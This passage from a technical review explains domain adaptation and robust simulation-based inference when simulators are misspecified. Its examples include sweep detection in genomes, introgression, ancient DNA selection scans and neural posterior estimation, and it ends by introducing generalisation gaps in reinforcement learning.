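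Suppose background selection has lowered diversity near genes in the real genomes but not in the simulations. Average diversity then helps distinguish real regions from simulated ones, so training pushes the extractor to discard it. The extractor can keep features that are similar in both sources, perhaps the length of the stretch that many chromosomes share around a site. The method works only if those features still contain enough evidence about selection. When the domain classifier can only guess between two equally common sources, its loss is −ln ½, or about 0.693.

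### Tests with known answers

Mo and Siepel added gradient reversal to two existing networks. ReLERNN estimates recombination rates from a table of genetic variants. SIA, the sweep detector described earlier, uses gene genealogies and also estimates the selection coefficient s, the reproductive advantage of the favoured variant. The team again used data from a richer simulator in place of real data, and used the true values from that simulator only to score the adapted networks, not to train them.

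The table gives ReLERNN's mean absolute error in units of 10⁻⁹ per position per generation. True rates were spread evenly between 0 and 62.5 in the same units.

| Training simulations | Target data | Standard network | Adapted network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant population size | The same | 4.05 | 4.13 |
| European history | The same | 4.28 | 3.93 |
| No background selection | Background selection | 5.60 | 4.41 |
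| Constant population size | European history | 8.06 | 5.45 |

Adaptation cut the error by 21% when the simulations omitted background selection and by 32% when they assumed the wrong history. A standard network had an error of 8.06 when trained on the wrong history and 4.28 when trained on the right one, so adaptation closed about 70% of that gap. The reported p-values are very small, but they reflect the 25,000 test cases and not the variation between training runs. The first two rows give a rough idea of that variation, because the two networks differed by up to 0.35 even though there was no mismatch to correct. The gains of 1.19 and 2.61 from adaptation are well above that.

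For SIA, the first test added a gene to the middle of each target region and put it under purifying selection, which removes harmful mutations. The second test imitated how a wrong population history arises in practice. Mo and Siepel simulated three populations that exchanged migrants, then used a standard program to infer the history from the resulting sequences. The program assumed constant population sizes between splits, and it dated one split much too recently. They generated the training simulations from this inferred history.

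In both tests, the adapted network performed almost as well as a network trained on labelled target data, and clearly better than the standard network. The improvement was largest for selection coefficients, which the standard network tended to overestimate.

Part of this gain came from correcting for the mismatch between exact genealogies in the training data and inferred ones in the target data. Adaptation helped even when that was the only mismatch. But developers can avoid this mismatch by inferring the training genealogies too, as the original SIA did, so the standard network was a weaker baseline than the published method. ReLERNN doesn't use genealogies, so its results are clearer evidence that adaptation can correct for a wrong history.

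Mo and Siepel then increased the mismatch in steps. The training simulations always had an effective population size of 10,000, while the target population shrank to 8,000, 5,000, 2,000 or 500 for a thousand generations. The adapted network performed worse as this bottleneck became more severe, but still outperformed the standard network at 500. When they added background selection and an eightfold error in the recombination rate, the adapted network had almost no power to detect sweeps.

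It also failed on values outside the simulated range. A network trained on selection coefficients from 0.01 to 0.02 couldn't estimate lower values, even though the unlabelled target data contained examples of them. But adaptation needed relatively little target data. With one target example for every ten simulated ones, accuracy dropped noticeably but stayed well above the standard network's.

Song and colleagues tested their own adversarial sweep detector in 16 scenarios where the recombination rate and the strength of selection differed from those in training. The direction of the differences mattered more than how many parameters differed. The width of a sweep's footprint is roughly proportional to s/r, where s is the strength of selection and r is the recombination rate, so raising both together leaves the footprint nearly unchanged. In those cases, the adapted detector was only slightly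 better than the best competing method. Its advantage was greatest when recombination was higher and selection weaker than in training, where that competitor could no longer tell two types of sweep apart. The competing methods used different inputs and architectures, so adaptation may not account for the whole difference.

### When sweeps are rarer than in the simulations

In Mo and Siepel's main tests, half of the simulated regions and half of the target regions contained sweeps. Sweeps are far rarer in real genomes. When the proportion of sweeps differs between the simulated and real data, matching the features can cause errors that an unadapted network would not make.

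Suppose sweeps make up 50% of the simulations and 20% of the real windows, and that training has made the distribution of features identical in both. A classifier that sees only the features must flag the same share, a, of each. The share it flags differs from the true share of sweeps by the false positives minus the missed sweeps, so its error rate is at least the size of that difference. Therefore

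source error + target error ≥ |a − 0.5| + |a − 0.2| ≥ 0.3

If the classifier is perfect on simulations, it flags 500 of every 1,000 real windows. Only 200 of the 1,000 contain sweeps, so at least 300 flags are wrong. The table shows the same calculation for other proportions.

| Real windows with sweeps | Lowest possible sum of the two error rates | Highest possible share of correct flags, if perfect on simulations |
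|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.30 | 40% |
| 5% | 0.45 | 10% |
| 1% | 0.49 | 2% |

If the simulator were wrong only about the proportion of sweeps, an unadapted network that made no errors on simulations would also make none on real data. Matching therefore causes all the errors in this example. It lowers the divergence in the Ben-David bound but raises the term that can't be measured.

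The usual correction for label shift can't fix this, because it requires each class to have the same features in both sources. If that were true and the class proportions differed, the overall feature distributions could match only if sweeps and neutral windows had identical features, and the features would then be useless for telling them apart.

Zhao and colleagues proved a more general limit in 2019 that also covers features that match only approximately. A simple version follows from the argument above. If the shares flagged in the two sources can differ by up to δ, the errors must sum to at least 0.3 − δ. Incomplete matching can therefore allow a good classifier.

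Mo and Siepel's own test of skewed data seems at first to contradict the limit. When sweeps made up 20% or 80% of the target data, the adapted network did worse than it did with balanced data but better than the standard network. It did worse than the standard network only when every target example was a sweep.

The results are compatible because the team used a different measure, the precision-recall curve on a balanced test set, which depends on how well a network ranks windows. Matching the features of simulated and real data can leave that ranking intact. If 20% of real windows are sweeps, training could give them the features of the clearest simulated sweeps and give some real neutral windows the features of weaker simulated sweeps. The real sweeps would still rank highest, although the network would flag too many windows as sweeps and its probabilities would be wrong. When all the target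 examples are sweeps, matching gives half of them the features of simulated neutral windows, so the ranking fails too. The matching was also probably incomplete, because the predictor's loss had the same weight as the domain classifier's.

DeGiorgio, Arnab and Fumagalli (2026), in *AI solutions for evolutionary genomics of nonmodel species*, warn that adaptation that ignores classes can go wrong because neutral windows are so numerous. They suggest methods with a separate domain classifier for each class, so that real sweeps are compared with simulated sweeps. Real windows have no labels, so these methods must rely on the network's guesses about which windows are sweeps, and early mistakes can reinforce themselves. They also suggest positive-unlabelled learning, which needs simulations only of sweeps. It treats the real genome as an unlabelled mixture of regions with and without sweeps, and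 learns from it what the regions without sweeps look like.

A simpler option is to change the mix of simulations given to the domain classifier. The predictor could still train on equal numbers of sweeps and neutral regions, while the domain classifier compares real windows with simulations that are, say, 99% neutral. The true proportion of sweeps is unknown, but 1% is a better guess than 50% for most genomes. The developer could try several proportions and see whether the list of detected sweeps changes.

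### Selection coefficients for human genes

Mo and Siepel also adapted SIA to the genomes of living Europeans. They sampled about a million sites for the target data and examined 12 sites that earlier studies had considered. The adapted and original networks classified the same seven as sweeps. The table compares the two networks' estimates of s.

| Gene | Original SIA | Adapted SIA | Other methods |
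|---|---|---|---|
| *LCT* | 0.010 | 0.0097 | About 0.01 |
| *OCA2* | 0.0056 | 0.0093 | 0.002 and 0.036 |
| *MC1R* | 0.0037 | 0.0027 | No selection |
| *KITLG* | 0.0019 | 0.0035 | 0.0161 |
| *ASIP* | 0.0019 | 0.0057 | 0.0974 |
| *TYR* | 0.0011 | 0.0028 | 0.0112 |
| *ABCC11* | 0.00035 | 0.0020 | About 0.01, in East Asians |

*LCT*, the gene behind adults' ability to digest milk, is the best-understood case. Both networks gave the accepted value for *LCT*, so it does not show that adaptation helped. The adapted network was more confident about every sweep. For *TYR*, it lowered the probability of neutrality from 0.384 to below 0.01. This higher confidence is only weak evidence of higher accuracy, because matching makes a network flag too many sites as sweeps when sweeps are more common in the simulations than in the real data. Here, half of the simulations were sweeps, while few of the million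 real sites can have been.

Ancient DNA could test some of these estimates. In the simplest model of selection, a variant's odds, p/(1 − p), grow by a factor of e^s each generation, where p is its frequency. Over 7,000 years, or about 250 generations, a variant that started at 50% would reach 62% if s were 0.0019, 71% if s were 0.0035, and 98% if s were 0.0161. Ancient genomes could easily rule out either the highest *KITLG* estimate or the two lower ones. Distinguishing the original network's estimate from the adapted one would be harder, because migration also changes frequencies.

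### Gene flow from an unsampled population

Introgression is the movement of genes from one population or species into another through interbreeding. Cobb and Smith (2025), in *The reasonable effectiveness of domain adaptation for inference of introgression*, trained a network to detect it between two sister populations. The network was almost perfectly accurate on data from the models used in training. Accuracy fell substantially when one of the two populations had received genes from an unsampled third population, which is called ghost introgression. A domain-adaptive version remained accurate, although the training simulations contained no ghost introgression.

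Cobb and Smith describe the method as requiring no knowledge of the target domain. They probably mean that the user doesn't need labels or a model of the ghost population. If the method uses the adversarial design that a later study of ancient DNA attributes to it, it still needs target data, because a domain classifier needs target examples to compare with simulations.

They then applied the method to brown bears. Those on Alaska's ABC Islands carry polar bear genes, and earlier work suggested that this could make tests report gene flow between brown bear populations that never interbred. As expected, adaptation reduced the support for gene flow between geographically isolated populations. But a network that had lost the ability to detect gene flow would give the same result. Running the adapted network on two bear populations known to have interbred would test whether it can still detect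 gene flow. Polar bear genomes are available, so researchers could also check the conclusion with a test that includes them instead of treating polar bears as a ghost population.

The label-shift limit could be severe here. If a network classifies a pair of populations as a whole, all the target data from one pair have the same correct label. This resembles the all-sweep test, in which adaptation did more harm than good. Pooling target data from many pairs, some with gene flow and some without, would reduce the risk.

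### Selection in ancient Eurasians

*The persistence and loss of hard selective sweeps amid admixture* (Harris, Mo and colleagues, 2026) is the largest application so far. The researchers searched 708 ancient European genomes, between about 6,500 and 1,345 years old, for two types of sweep. In a hard sweep, one copy of a beneficial mutation spreads, so a single haplotype (the series of variants along one chromosome) becomes common. In a soft sweep, several haplotypes carrying the mutation spread together. The sample included 177 genomes from each of four periods, and on average a genome lacked data at 43% of positions.

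The network's input was an image of 150 chromosomes by 201 variable positions, with the most common haplotypes at the top. *The persistence and loss of hard selective sweeps amid ancient human admixture* (Harris, Mo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the training. Half of the 800,000 simulations under each demographic model were neutral, and the rest were split equally between hard and soft sweeps. Real genomes passed only through the domain classifier. The weight λ rose from 0 towards 1 during training, so that the domain classifier would not disturb the features early on, when it was still poorly trained.

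In tests on simulated targets, adaptation helped in every mismatched scenario, but only modestly. The adapted network's area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.814 when the simulations wrongly assumed a constant population size, and 0.80 when they had 5% missing data instead of 43%. The adapted network never did as well as one trained on matching data. For the real scan, the team therefore put the known population mixing and the 43% of missing data into the simulator, and used adaptation for the remaining differences.

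The scan found 48 sweeps in the ancient genomes, 32 of which were new, and classified all of them as hard. Several checks used real data:

- The network detected the *LCT* sweep only in the latest ancient period and in living Europeans. This fits other evidence that the variant was absent from Europe before the Bronze Age.
- On fruit fly genomes, a version trained for that species recovered three well-established soft sweeps and classified them as soft, so the method does not label everything as hard.
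- An older statistic, H12, measures how common the most frequent haplotypes are. It was unusually high at 23 of the 48 sweeps, and it and a related statistic favoured a hard sweep at 22 of these.
- Networks trained with two other sets of simulations found 44 of the same sweeps.

The first two checks are the most persuasive because the answers came from outside the study. Agreement between the three networks suggests the results don't depend on one assumed history, but all three used the same real genomes and method. At more than half of the 48 sites, H12 was no higher than neutral regions could produce. The network may be more sensitive than H12, or some of these detections may be false.

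False detections are a serious concern because the network scans so many windows. Each window spans about 450,000 letters and starts ten variable positions after the previous one, which gives roughly 130,000 windows per period. If the network wrongly flagged one neutral window in a thousand, it would produce about 130 false detections per period. The team averaged neighbouring windows and merged adjacent detections, which would reduce that number. Good scores on simulations, half of which contain sweeps, can't establish a false-positive rate as low as one in a thousand. Additional ancient genomes from the same places and periods could test the 32 new sweeps, since the same haplotypes should also be common in those genomes if the sweeps are real.

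It is less certain that every sweep was hard than that the best-supported sweeps exist. When the team simulated soft sweeps from variants already present in the population, instead of from new mutations, the network found 53 sweeps and classified nine as soft. It gave these nine classifications probabilities of at most 0.44, compared with 0.33 for guessing among three classes. With a probability threshold of 0.66, 15 hard sweeps and no soft ones remained.

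The results also show that the domain classifier's loss can mislead. The 2025 version reports that the loss levelled off at about 0.693, the value expected if simulated and real features were indistinguishable. A network that performs well on these simulations flags about half of them. In the oldest real genomes, the network found 24 sweeps, which would cover less than 2% of the genome even if each were two million letters wide. The shares flagged are so different that the features must still have differed. A domain classifier that used only the predictor's answer could have reached a loss of about 0.52. The incomplete matching was probably fortunate, because complete matching would have made the network flag half of the genome.

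### Small and mixed data sets

Many biological data sets are much smaller than the image collections used to develop these methods. Orouji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Domain adaptation in small-scale and heterogeneous biological datasets*, note that a typical brain-imaging or microbiome study has a few dozen to a few hundred samples but thousands of features. With so few samples, a domain classifier can memorise which are real, and the reversed gradient then removes accidental differences. Missing values are common, features may not correspond between data sets, and laboratories process their data differently. If the source and target have too little in common, adaptation can make the model perform worse, an effect called negative transfer.

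Population genetics partly avoids the shortage because one genome contains thousands of windows. But the windows come from the same people, so, like galaxies from one simulated universe, they are not independent. DeGiorgio and colleagues tested an adversarial network on simulated data from only ten individuals with uncertain genotypes. It detected sweeps better than a standard network when the target population had gone through a bottleneck that was missing from the training data.

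Mixed samples need careful preparation before training, because the domain classifier may otherwise learn to detect differences between laboratories. Harris and colleagues kept only ancient samples that had received the same chemical treatment, trimmed the damaged ends of the DNA fragments, and restricted the modern genomes to the positions measured in the ancient ones. They also trained a separate network for living Europeans.

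### Settings, warning signs and better simulators

The target data should come from the genomes the developer will use the model on, filtered in the same way. The reversal layer usually goes after the convolutional layers, by which point the network has reduced the input to a compact set of features. Mo and Siepel gave the two losses equal weight throughout and suggest a larger λ when the mismatch is worse. A larger λ also worsens the label-shift problem, so the developer should not raise it just to bring the domain classifier's loss up to 0.693.

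Choosing λ and the stopping point is difficult without real labels. For the real scan, Harris and colleagues considered only epochs (passes through the training data) after the fourth, when λ was above 0.5, and chose the one with the best score on simulations. This excludes the least adapted versions, but a good score on simulations doesn't show which of the others works best on real genomes. To help with the choice, the developer can treat a second simulator's output as unlabelled target data, try several settings, and score them against the withheld labels. The second simulator should have a realistic proportion of sweeps, and the score should include the number of false detections as well as the ranking.

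Several signs suggest that adaptation is failing or unnecessary:

- The domain classifier's loss is high from the start. The two sources already look alike to the network, so adaptation has little to correct. In Mo and Siepel's tests, using it anyway cost almost nothing.
- The loss starts very low and takes many epochs to rise. Mo and Siepel saw this when the mismatch was severe.
- A new domain classifier, trained on the finished features, still separates the sources easily. The original one had stopped working, and the features had not become the same.
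- The network flags about the same share of real windows as of simulated ones, although sweeps should be much rarer in the genome.
- Well-established sweeps disappear from the results, or the list changes substantially with λ or the random seed.

Improving the simulator is the better choice when the developer knows what it omits and can add it easily. Missing data and errors in inferred genealogies, for example, are both easy to reproduce in training. A better simulator is also necessary when real values may fall outside the simulated range, or when the omitted process resembles the signal, as background selection can resemble a sweep. Matching can't separate the two, but a network trained on labelled simulations of both might learn a subtler difference between them.

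Adaptation is more useful for processes that are unknown or too slow to simulate. Harris and colleagues found it too slow to simulate sweeps from existing variation under the full history of European population mixing, so they assumed a constant population size and relied on adaptation to handle the resulting mismatch. The domain classifier can also help improve the simulator. If it distinguishes simulated from real data by a pattern that geneticists can identify, such as low diversity near genes, the developer can add the process responsible to the simulator and retrain the model with a smaller mismatch.

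## Estimating parameters when the simulator is wrong

Many simulators have parameters that nobody can measure directly, such as the recombination rate of a genome or the infection rate of an epidemic. Neural posterior estimation, which Phyloformer 2 applies to trees, can estimate such parameters too. *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of inferring the angle of a throw from the distance the ball travelled. For a 13-metre throw, a network trained on 1,000 simulated throws gives two separate ranges of angles, because a low throw and a high throw can both travel that far.

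### A guarantee that averages over simulations

The network's training loss, the average of −log q(θ | x) over simulated pairs of parameters θ and data x, equals

E[KL(p(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x))] + constant

where p(θ | x) is the exact posterior under the simulator, q is the network's distribution, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL is zero only when the two match. As O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, point out, the expectation runs over the simulator's own distribution of data. Data that the simulator produces often count heavily, and data that it never produces do not count at all. A network can therefore reach the lowest possible loss and still give a meaningless answer for an observation unlike any simulation.

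In *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, Kelly, Frazier and colleagues (2026) divide the network's excess error at a single observation into two parts. Estimation error arises when simulations near the observation have too little influence on training, and better-placed simulations reduce it. Extrapolation error arises when no simulations lie near the observation, and more runs of the same simulator do not reduce it.

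### A faulty instrument

Suppose a simulator draws 100 observations from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and variance 1. In the real data, a faulty instrument produces 5 to 10 of the 100 observations.

With a nearly flat prior, the exact posterior for μ is centred on the sample mean and has a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1. The faulty readings raise the sample mean by 0.5, or five posterior standard deviations. If the true μ is 0, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.7. This error comes from the model, since the posterior calculation is exact. More data from the same instrument would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

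A network can add extrapolation error. Suppose its inputs are the sample mean and the sample variance. In simulations, the sample variance stays close to 1, with a standard deviation of √(2/99) = 0.14. In the real data it is about 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 5² = 3.25, which is about 16 standard deviations above the simulated average. The exact posterior does not depend on the sample variance, because the model treats the variance as known. But the network learned to ignore the sample variance only for values near 1, so training did not constrain its output at 3.25.

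Removing the variance from the inputs would prevent the extrapolation but leave the model error. The network would then reproduce the exact posterior, which is narrow but off by 0.5.

### What the usual checks miss

The simplest check is to compare each observed summary with its simulated values. Here the variance fails, but a sample mean of 0.5 is typical of the simulations, so a developer who checked only the mean would miss the problem.

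Many networks learn their own summaries by compressing the data into a few numbers. A distance test compares those numbers for real and simulated data, often using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) described earlier for distributions of trees. It can detect unusual combinations of summaries even when each summary looks normal on its own. But like the detectors of unfamiliar inputs described earlier, it can miss differences that training did not require the network to represent. In this example the sample mean contains all the information about μ, so the network may discard the variance, which is the only sign that the simulator is wrong. The test can also miss small shifts. In *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026) corrected their data only when a distance test flagged a problem. Their errors suddenly fell as the outliers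 moved further away, which they attribute to the test missing the smaller shifts.

A posterior predictive check, described earlier for alignments, would detect the faulty instrument because data simulated from the inferred parameters would match the real mean but not the real variance. A good match, however, doesn't show that the stated uncertainty is right. In a test by O'Callaghan and colleagues on simulated tumours, a standard network matched the observed data slightly better than their robust method (an average distance of 1.56 versus 1.72), but its posteriors were far too narrow, while those of the robust method were well calibrated.

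Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman (2025), in *Robust Simulation Based Inference*, test whether any parameter value makes the model fit the real data. They measure the distance from the real data to the closest distribution the model can produce, then repeat the measurement on data simulated from the model. They reject the model if, for every parameter value, the real data's distance is unusually large compared with those of the simulated data. They tried this on data from a heavy-tailed distribution, using a normal distribution with variance 1 as the model. A version based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, rejected the model in all 50 trials. A version based on the largest gap between cumulative distributions failed to reject it in 8.

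Checks of this kind cannot detect an error that has exactly the same effect on the data as a different parameter value. If the instrument added 0.5 to every observation, the data would still be normal with variance 1, and every summary would look ordinary.

### Modelling the error and focusing the training

Robust neural posterior estimation, which Ward and colleagues proposed in 2022, treats each observed summary as a simulated summary plus an error. The error usually comes from a narrow distribution, called the spike, but sometimes from a very wide one, called the slab. A second network learns h(s), the distribution of summaries that the simulator produces. The method then samples cleaned summaries s with probability proportional to

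p(observed summaries | s) × h(s)

and passes them to the ordinary posterior network. For the faulty instrument, it would attribute the excess variance to a slab error and replace 3.25 with a value near 1, which ends the extrapolation. It would leave the sample mean at about 0.5, because the simulator often produces such means, so the model error would remain.

The cleaning step works only if both networks are accurate near the observation, and a wide prior can prevent that. Kelly and colleagues cite a model of a brain cell in which 99.98% of simulations from the prior had undefined features. Their remedy, preconditioning, gives each simulation a weight w(s) that is larger when its summaries are closer to the observed ones. Because the weight depends only on the summaries, it cancels out of the posterior:

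w(s) p(θ, s) / ∫ w(s) p(θ, s) dθ = p(θ | s)

The combination was tested on 200 observations from a Weibull distribution, with 5% contamination by values around −1. The data were summarized by their mean, variance and minimum. A Weibull distribution produces only positive values, so no simulation could match the negative minimum. Some values of the unknown shape parameter also produced enormous variances that dominated training. Each method had 20,000 simulations. One form of preconditioning used random forests to find simulations similar to the observed data, and the other used a short pilot run to discard distant ones.

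| Method | Typical error in shape | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 1.01 | 0% |
| Error model only | 5.29 | 30% |
| Preconditioning only, forest | 0.40 | 19% |
| Both, forest | 0.07 | 85% |
| Both, pilot run | 0.09 | 98% |

Neither remedy was enough alone. The "true" shape in this table, 0.789, is the value that best reproduces the mean and variance of the contaminated data. The good scores therefore show that the combined method stopped extrapolating, but the contamination may still affect its estimate.

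The team also fitted growth curves from four mouse tumours, whose real parameters are unknown, so only the fit could be scored. For one mouse, the forest version with the error model cut the median distance between simulated and observed curves from 1.147 to 0.328. For another, the distance fell only from 0.373 to 0.300. Preconditioning is slower than reusing a trained network, because each new observation needs its own weights and training.

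### Learning the error from many observations

The spike and slab fix the form of the error in advance, but a developer with many unlabelled real observations can estimate it instead. O'Callaghan and colleagues first train a network to imitate the simulator's likelihood. They then add normally distributed noise to its output, and adjust the noise and the posterior network together to make the real observations as probable as possible. Finally, they train the posterior network further on simulations with the learned noise added.

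The experiments covered four tasks, each with 100,000 simulations and 10,000 "real" observations generated by altered simulators. The table shows a calibration score that is 0 when posteriors have the right width on average, negative when they are too narrow and positive when they are too wide. The fixed-noise method trains on simulations with spike-and-slab noise, and the matching method makes real and simulated summaries similar.

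| Task and alteration | Standard | Matching | Fixed noise | Learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour with cells missing from its core | −0.44 | −0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Epidemic with weekend reporting delays | −0.45 | −0.48 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Pendulum with four times the expected noise | −0.45 | −0.39 | −0.21 | 0.19 |
| Spectra from an unusual group of stars | −0.29 | −0.24 | −0.49 | 0.01 |

Fixed noise worked when it resembled the actual alteration but failed badly on the stars. Learned noise came closest to zero overall, though it made the pendulum's posteriors too wide and raised its typical parameter error from 0.06 to 0.09.

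Zero-mean noise cannot remove a constant bias, but it can make the uncertainty more realistic. Suppose a laboratory has many data sets from the faulty instrument, and their true means follow a standard normal prior. The sample means would then centre on 0.5 instead of 0. The best-fitting noise would have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the posterior standard deviation would grow from 0.1 to about 0.45. For a data set with μ = 0, the truth would be less than one posterior standard deviation from the estimate.

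This depends on knowing the prior, since a bias of 0.5 and a population whose true mean is 0.5 produce the same sample means. The method also needs enough data to estimate the noise. In O'Callaghan and colleagues' tests, it was stable with more than 100 real observations but gave poor coverage with very few.

### Choosing or adjusting the summaries

Using a summary statistic that outliers barely affect, such as the median, can directly reduce the error caused by a wrong simulator. The faulty data raise the mean by 0.5 but the median by only about 0.14. A posterior based on the median has a standard deviation of about 0.125, so the error falls from five standard deviations to about one.

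Khoo and colleagues' minimum-distance summaries adjust the input of a trained network. A second network, trained on the same simulations, predicts the distribution of individual observations for each value of the summary. Given a real data set, the method searches for the summary whose predicted observations are closest to the real ones by MMD, and passes that summary to the original network. MMD limits the influence of outliers because it compares observations using a similarity score that falls to nearly zero at large distances. For the faulty instrument, with a Gaussian similarity score of width 1, the closest normal distribution has a mean only about 0.01 above the truth.

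In one demonstration, the team shifted 20 of 100 two-dimensional observations by 8 units. The adjusted summary came close to the summary of the clean data, and the original network then recovered the true parameters. The method could perform worse when a large share of the data was contaminated, and the team's robustness theorem covers only very small amounts of contamination. On epidemic curves with weekend reporting delays, the method beat the standard network but not one trained with fixed noise, perhaps because a reporting delay changes a curve slightly instead of turning it into an outlier.

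### Using real cases with known parameters

A few real cases with known parameters can reveal a bias that unlabelled data cannot. Suppose the laboratory knows the true mean for ten data sets from the faulty instrument, each with 10 bad readings out of 100. The average difference between the sample mean and the true mean estimates the bias of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1/√10, or about 0.03. Subtracting that bias from new estimates corrects the model error, as long as the fault stays the same.

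RoPE, which Wehenkel and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends this idea to complex data. It uses the known cases to adjust the network's summaries so that real and simulated observations with the same parameters have similar summaries. It then matches real observations to simulated ones by optimal transport, which minimises the total distance between matched points. For each real observation, it averages the posteriors of the matched simulations.

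In *MA-SBI*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) compared RoPE with their own method, which corrects observations using text about the conditions in which they arose. On a model of how people make quick decisions, their simplified version of RoPE closed 80% of the gap between a standard network and an ideal correction, and their method closed 101%. RoPE did better on an epidemic with weekend delays.

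The comparison favours the text method in one respect, because its main version learns from the difference between each real observation and a simulation run with the same inputs. The artificial tests supply these pairs automatically, but scientists who don't know the real parameters usually can't produce them. RoPE's requirement is also hard to meet, since it was given 500 cases with known parameters in the main comparison.

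### When matching real and simulated data helps

Domain adaptation needs only unlabelled real data. For parameter estimation, the training loss becomes

average of −log q(θ | summaries) + λ × distance between real and simulated summaries

where λ sets the strength of the matching. Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025), in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, tested two ways of reducing the distance: MMD and the gradient reversal used in population genetics.

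In their larger experiment, a network had to recover a 256-pixel image of a handwritten digit from a blurred version. They trained it on 50,000 digits from one collection, then changed either the digits or the camera. The table shows the normalised error with λ = 0.1 for both matching methods.

| Change in the real data | Standard | Fixed noise | Gradient reversal | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from another collection | 0.252 | 0.312 | 0.344 | 0.322 |
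| More blur | 0.169 | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.323 |
| 10% of pixels turned black or white | 0.326 | 0.176 | 0.207 | 0.253 |
| Two rows turned black | 0.326 | 0.202 | 0.173 | 0.175 |

Matching helped with most changes to the camera, because stray pixels and black rows contain no information about the digit, so the network loses little by ignoring them. It was harmful when the digits themselves changed. The second collection has narrower margins, so the prior was wrong, and the difference between real and simulated images was evidence about the answer. Matching removed some of that evidence and made the network rely more on the wrong prior. The same thing happens in population genetics when sweeps are rarer in the genome than in the simulations.

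Daolang Huang and colleagues had earlier suggested that MMD matching was robust to a shift in the prior. Elsemüller and colleagues could not reproduce this finding, which they note was based on a single test observation.

The distance between summaries is a poor measure of success. For the new digits, gradient reversal cut the distance from 0.249 to 0.016, but the error rose. For the extra blur, MMD reduced the distance to zero by making the summaries almost uninformative, and a weaker setting of λ = 0.01 lowered the error from 0.323 to 0.134. Elsemüller and colleagues recommend checking the distance first and then using a posterior predictive check to see whether matching improved the fit. The second check correctly showed a worse fit for the new digits. Scores on simulated data can't replace these checks, because in a smaller experiment with normal distributions, gradient reversal did well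 on simulations but failed badly on the altered data.

### What to estimate when no parameter is true

In the faulty instrument example, whether 0.5 is wrong depends on where the ten high readings come from and what the scientist wants to estimate. If the readings are errors, the scientist wants to recover 0. If they come from real but unusual members of a population, and the scientist wants the population's average, 0.5 is right.

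Tomaselli and colleagues argue for a target that exists even when the model is wrong. Their projection parameter is the value whose distribution p_θ comes closest to the true distribution p:

θ* = the θ that minimises d(p_θ, p)

The answer depends on the distance measure d. Maximum likelihood corresponds to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives 0.5 in the example. The integrated squared difference between the two densities gives about 0.001, because a small separate group of observations has little effect on it.

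The method builds a confidence set by splitting the data in half. It uses one half to choose a preliminary estimate and the other to test whether each candidate value fits significantly worse than that estimate. The set consists of the candidates that don't. By definition, the projection parameter fits at least as well as any other value, so the set should contain it at the stated rate even if the model is wrong.

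They tested this in 50 trials by fitting a normal distribution to data from a distorted one. Their robust 95% sets contained the projection parameter for the distance used to build them in 98% to 100% of trials. Likelihood-based sets contained the target for one distance in 16% of trials and the targets for two others in none. This comparison puts the likelihood method at a disadvantage because it estimates a different target, and the table does not show how often its sets contained that target. The robust sets were also 6 to 11 times as long as the likelihood-based sets. Even with a correct model, they were at least three times as long for the mean.

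O'Callaghan and colleagues instead assume that the parameter has a physical meaning and that an unmodelled corruption has distorted the data without changing that meaning. Their goal is to recover the physical value, which requires a good description of the corruption. Estimating the projection parameter requires no such description, but it may not be the quantity the scientist cares about. If the instrument added 0.5 to every reading, the projection parameter would be 0.5 too high under every measure of distance, and a valid confidence set for it would reliably contain that wrong value.

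Scores for robust methods are comparable only if they are measured against the same target. Khoo and colleagues scored their estimates against the parameters that generated the clean data, while Kelly and colleagues' Weibull test used the value that best fitted part of the contaminated data.

### Conformal intervals for epidemics

Networks can also estimate epidemic parameters from the phylogenetic tree of virus samples, and researchers have used conformal prediction to calculate intervals for these estimates. Suppose a network estimates the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. The developer runs it on 999 new simulated trees and ranks the absolute errors. If the 950th smallest error is 0.3, the 95% interval for a new tree is the estimate plus or minus 0.3.

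The guarantee comes from exchangeability. If the new tree came from the same simulator, its error would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks and so have a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate, because a less accurate network gets a wider interval. But a real tree does not come from the simulator. Health workers may have found cases by tracing contacts, while the simulator sampled them at random. If the errors are normally distributed and this difference adds a bias of 0.3, coverage falls from 95% to about 50%.

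Importance weighting can restore coverage under covariate shift, but not when the same tree corresponds to a different reproduction number in reality than in the simulator. Calibrating on real outbreaks would help, but few have a known reproduction number. Arunkumar and colleagues point out that even an interval with correct coverage would leave the estimate biased. In this example, widening the interval to plus or minus 0.55 would bring coverage back to 95%, but the estimate would still be 0.3 too high on average.

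## Why reinforcement learning policies fail in new environments

The networks described so far return one answer for each input. A reinforcement learning policy makes a series of decisions in the same environment, so it can sometimes detect that an action went wrong and try another. Standard training rarely teaches it to do this, because a policy that has mastered its training environments no longer makes mistakes there that it could learn to recover from.

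### Contexts and the generalisation gap

Kirk and colleagues describe a family of related environments as a contextual Markov decision process. A Markov decision process has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward function and a distribution of starting states. The contextual version adds the context c introduced earlier, which is drawn at random for each episode. The context can change everything except the set of possible actions. In Procgen, the context is the random seed that generates a level. In medicine, it could be the patient, since the same treatment affects people differently. The agent may or may not be able to observe the context.

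Let R(π, C) be the average return of policy π over a set of contexts C. Then

generalisation gap = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

A small gap between training and test return does not show that a policy generalizes well. A policy that acts at random has a gap near zero because it does equally badly everywhere, and an easier set of test contexts can hide overfitting. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging policies mainly by their return on the test contexts.

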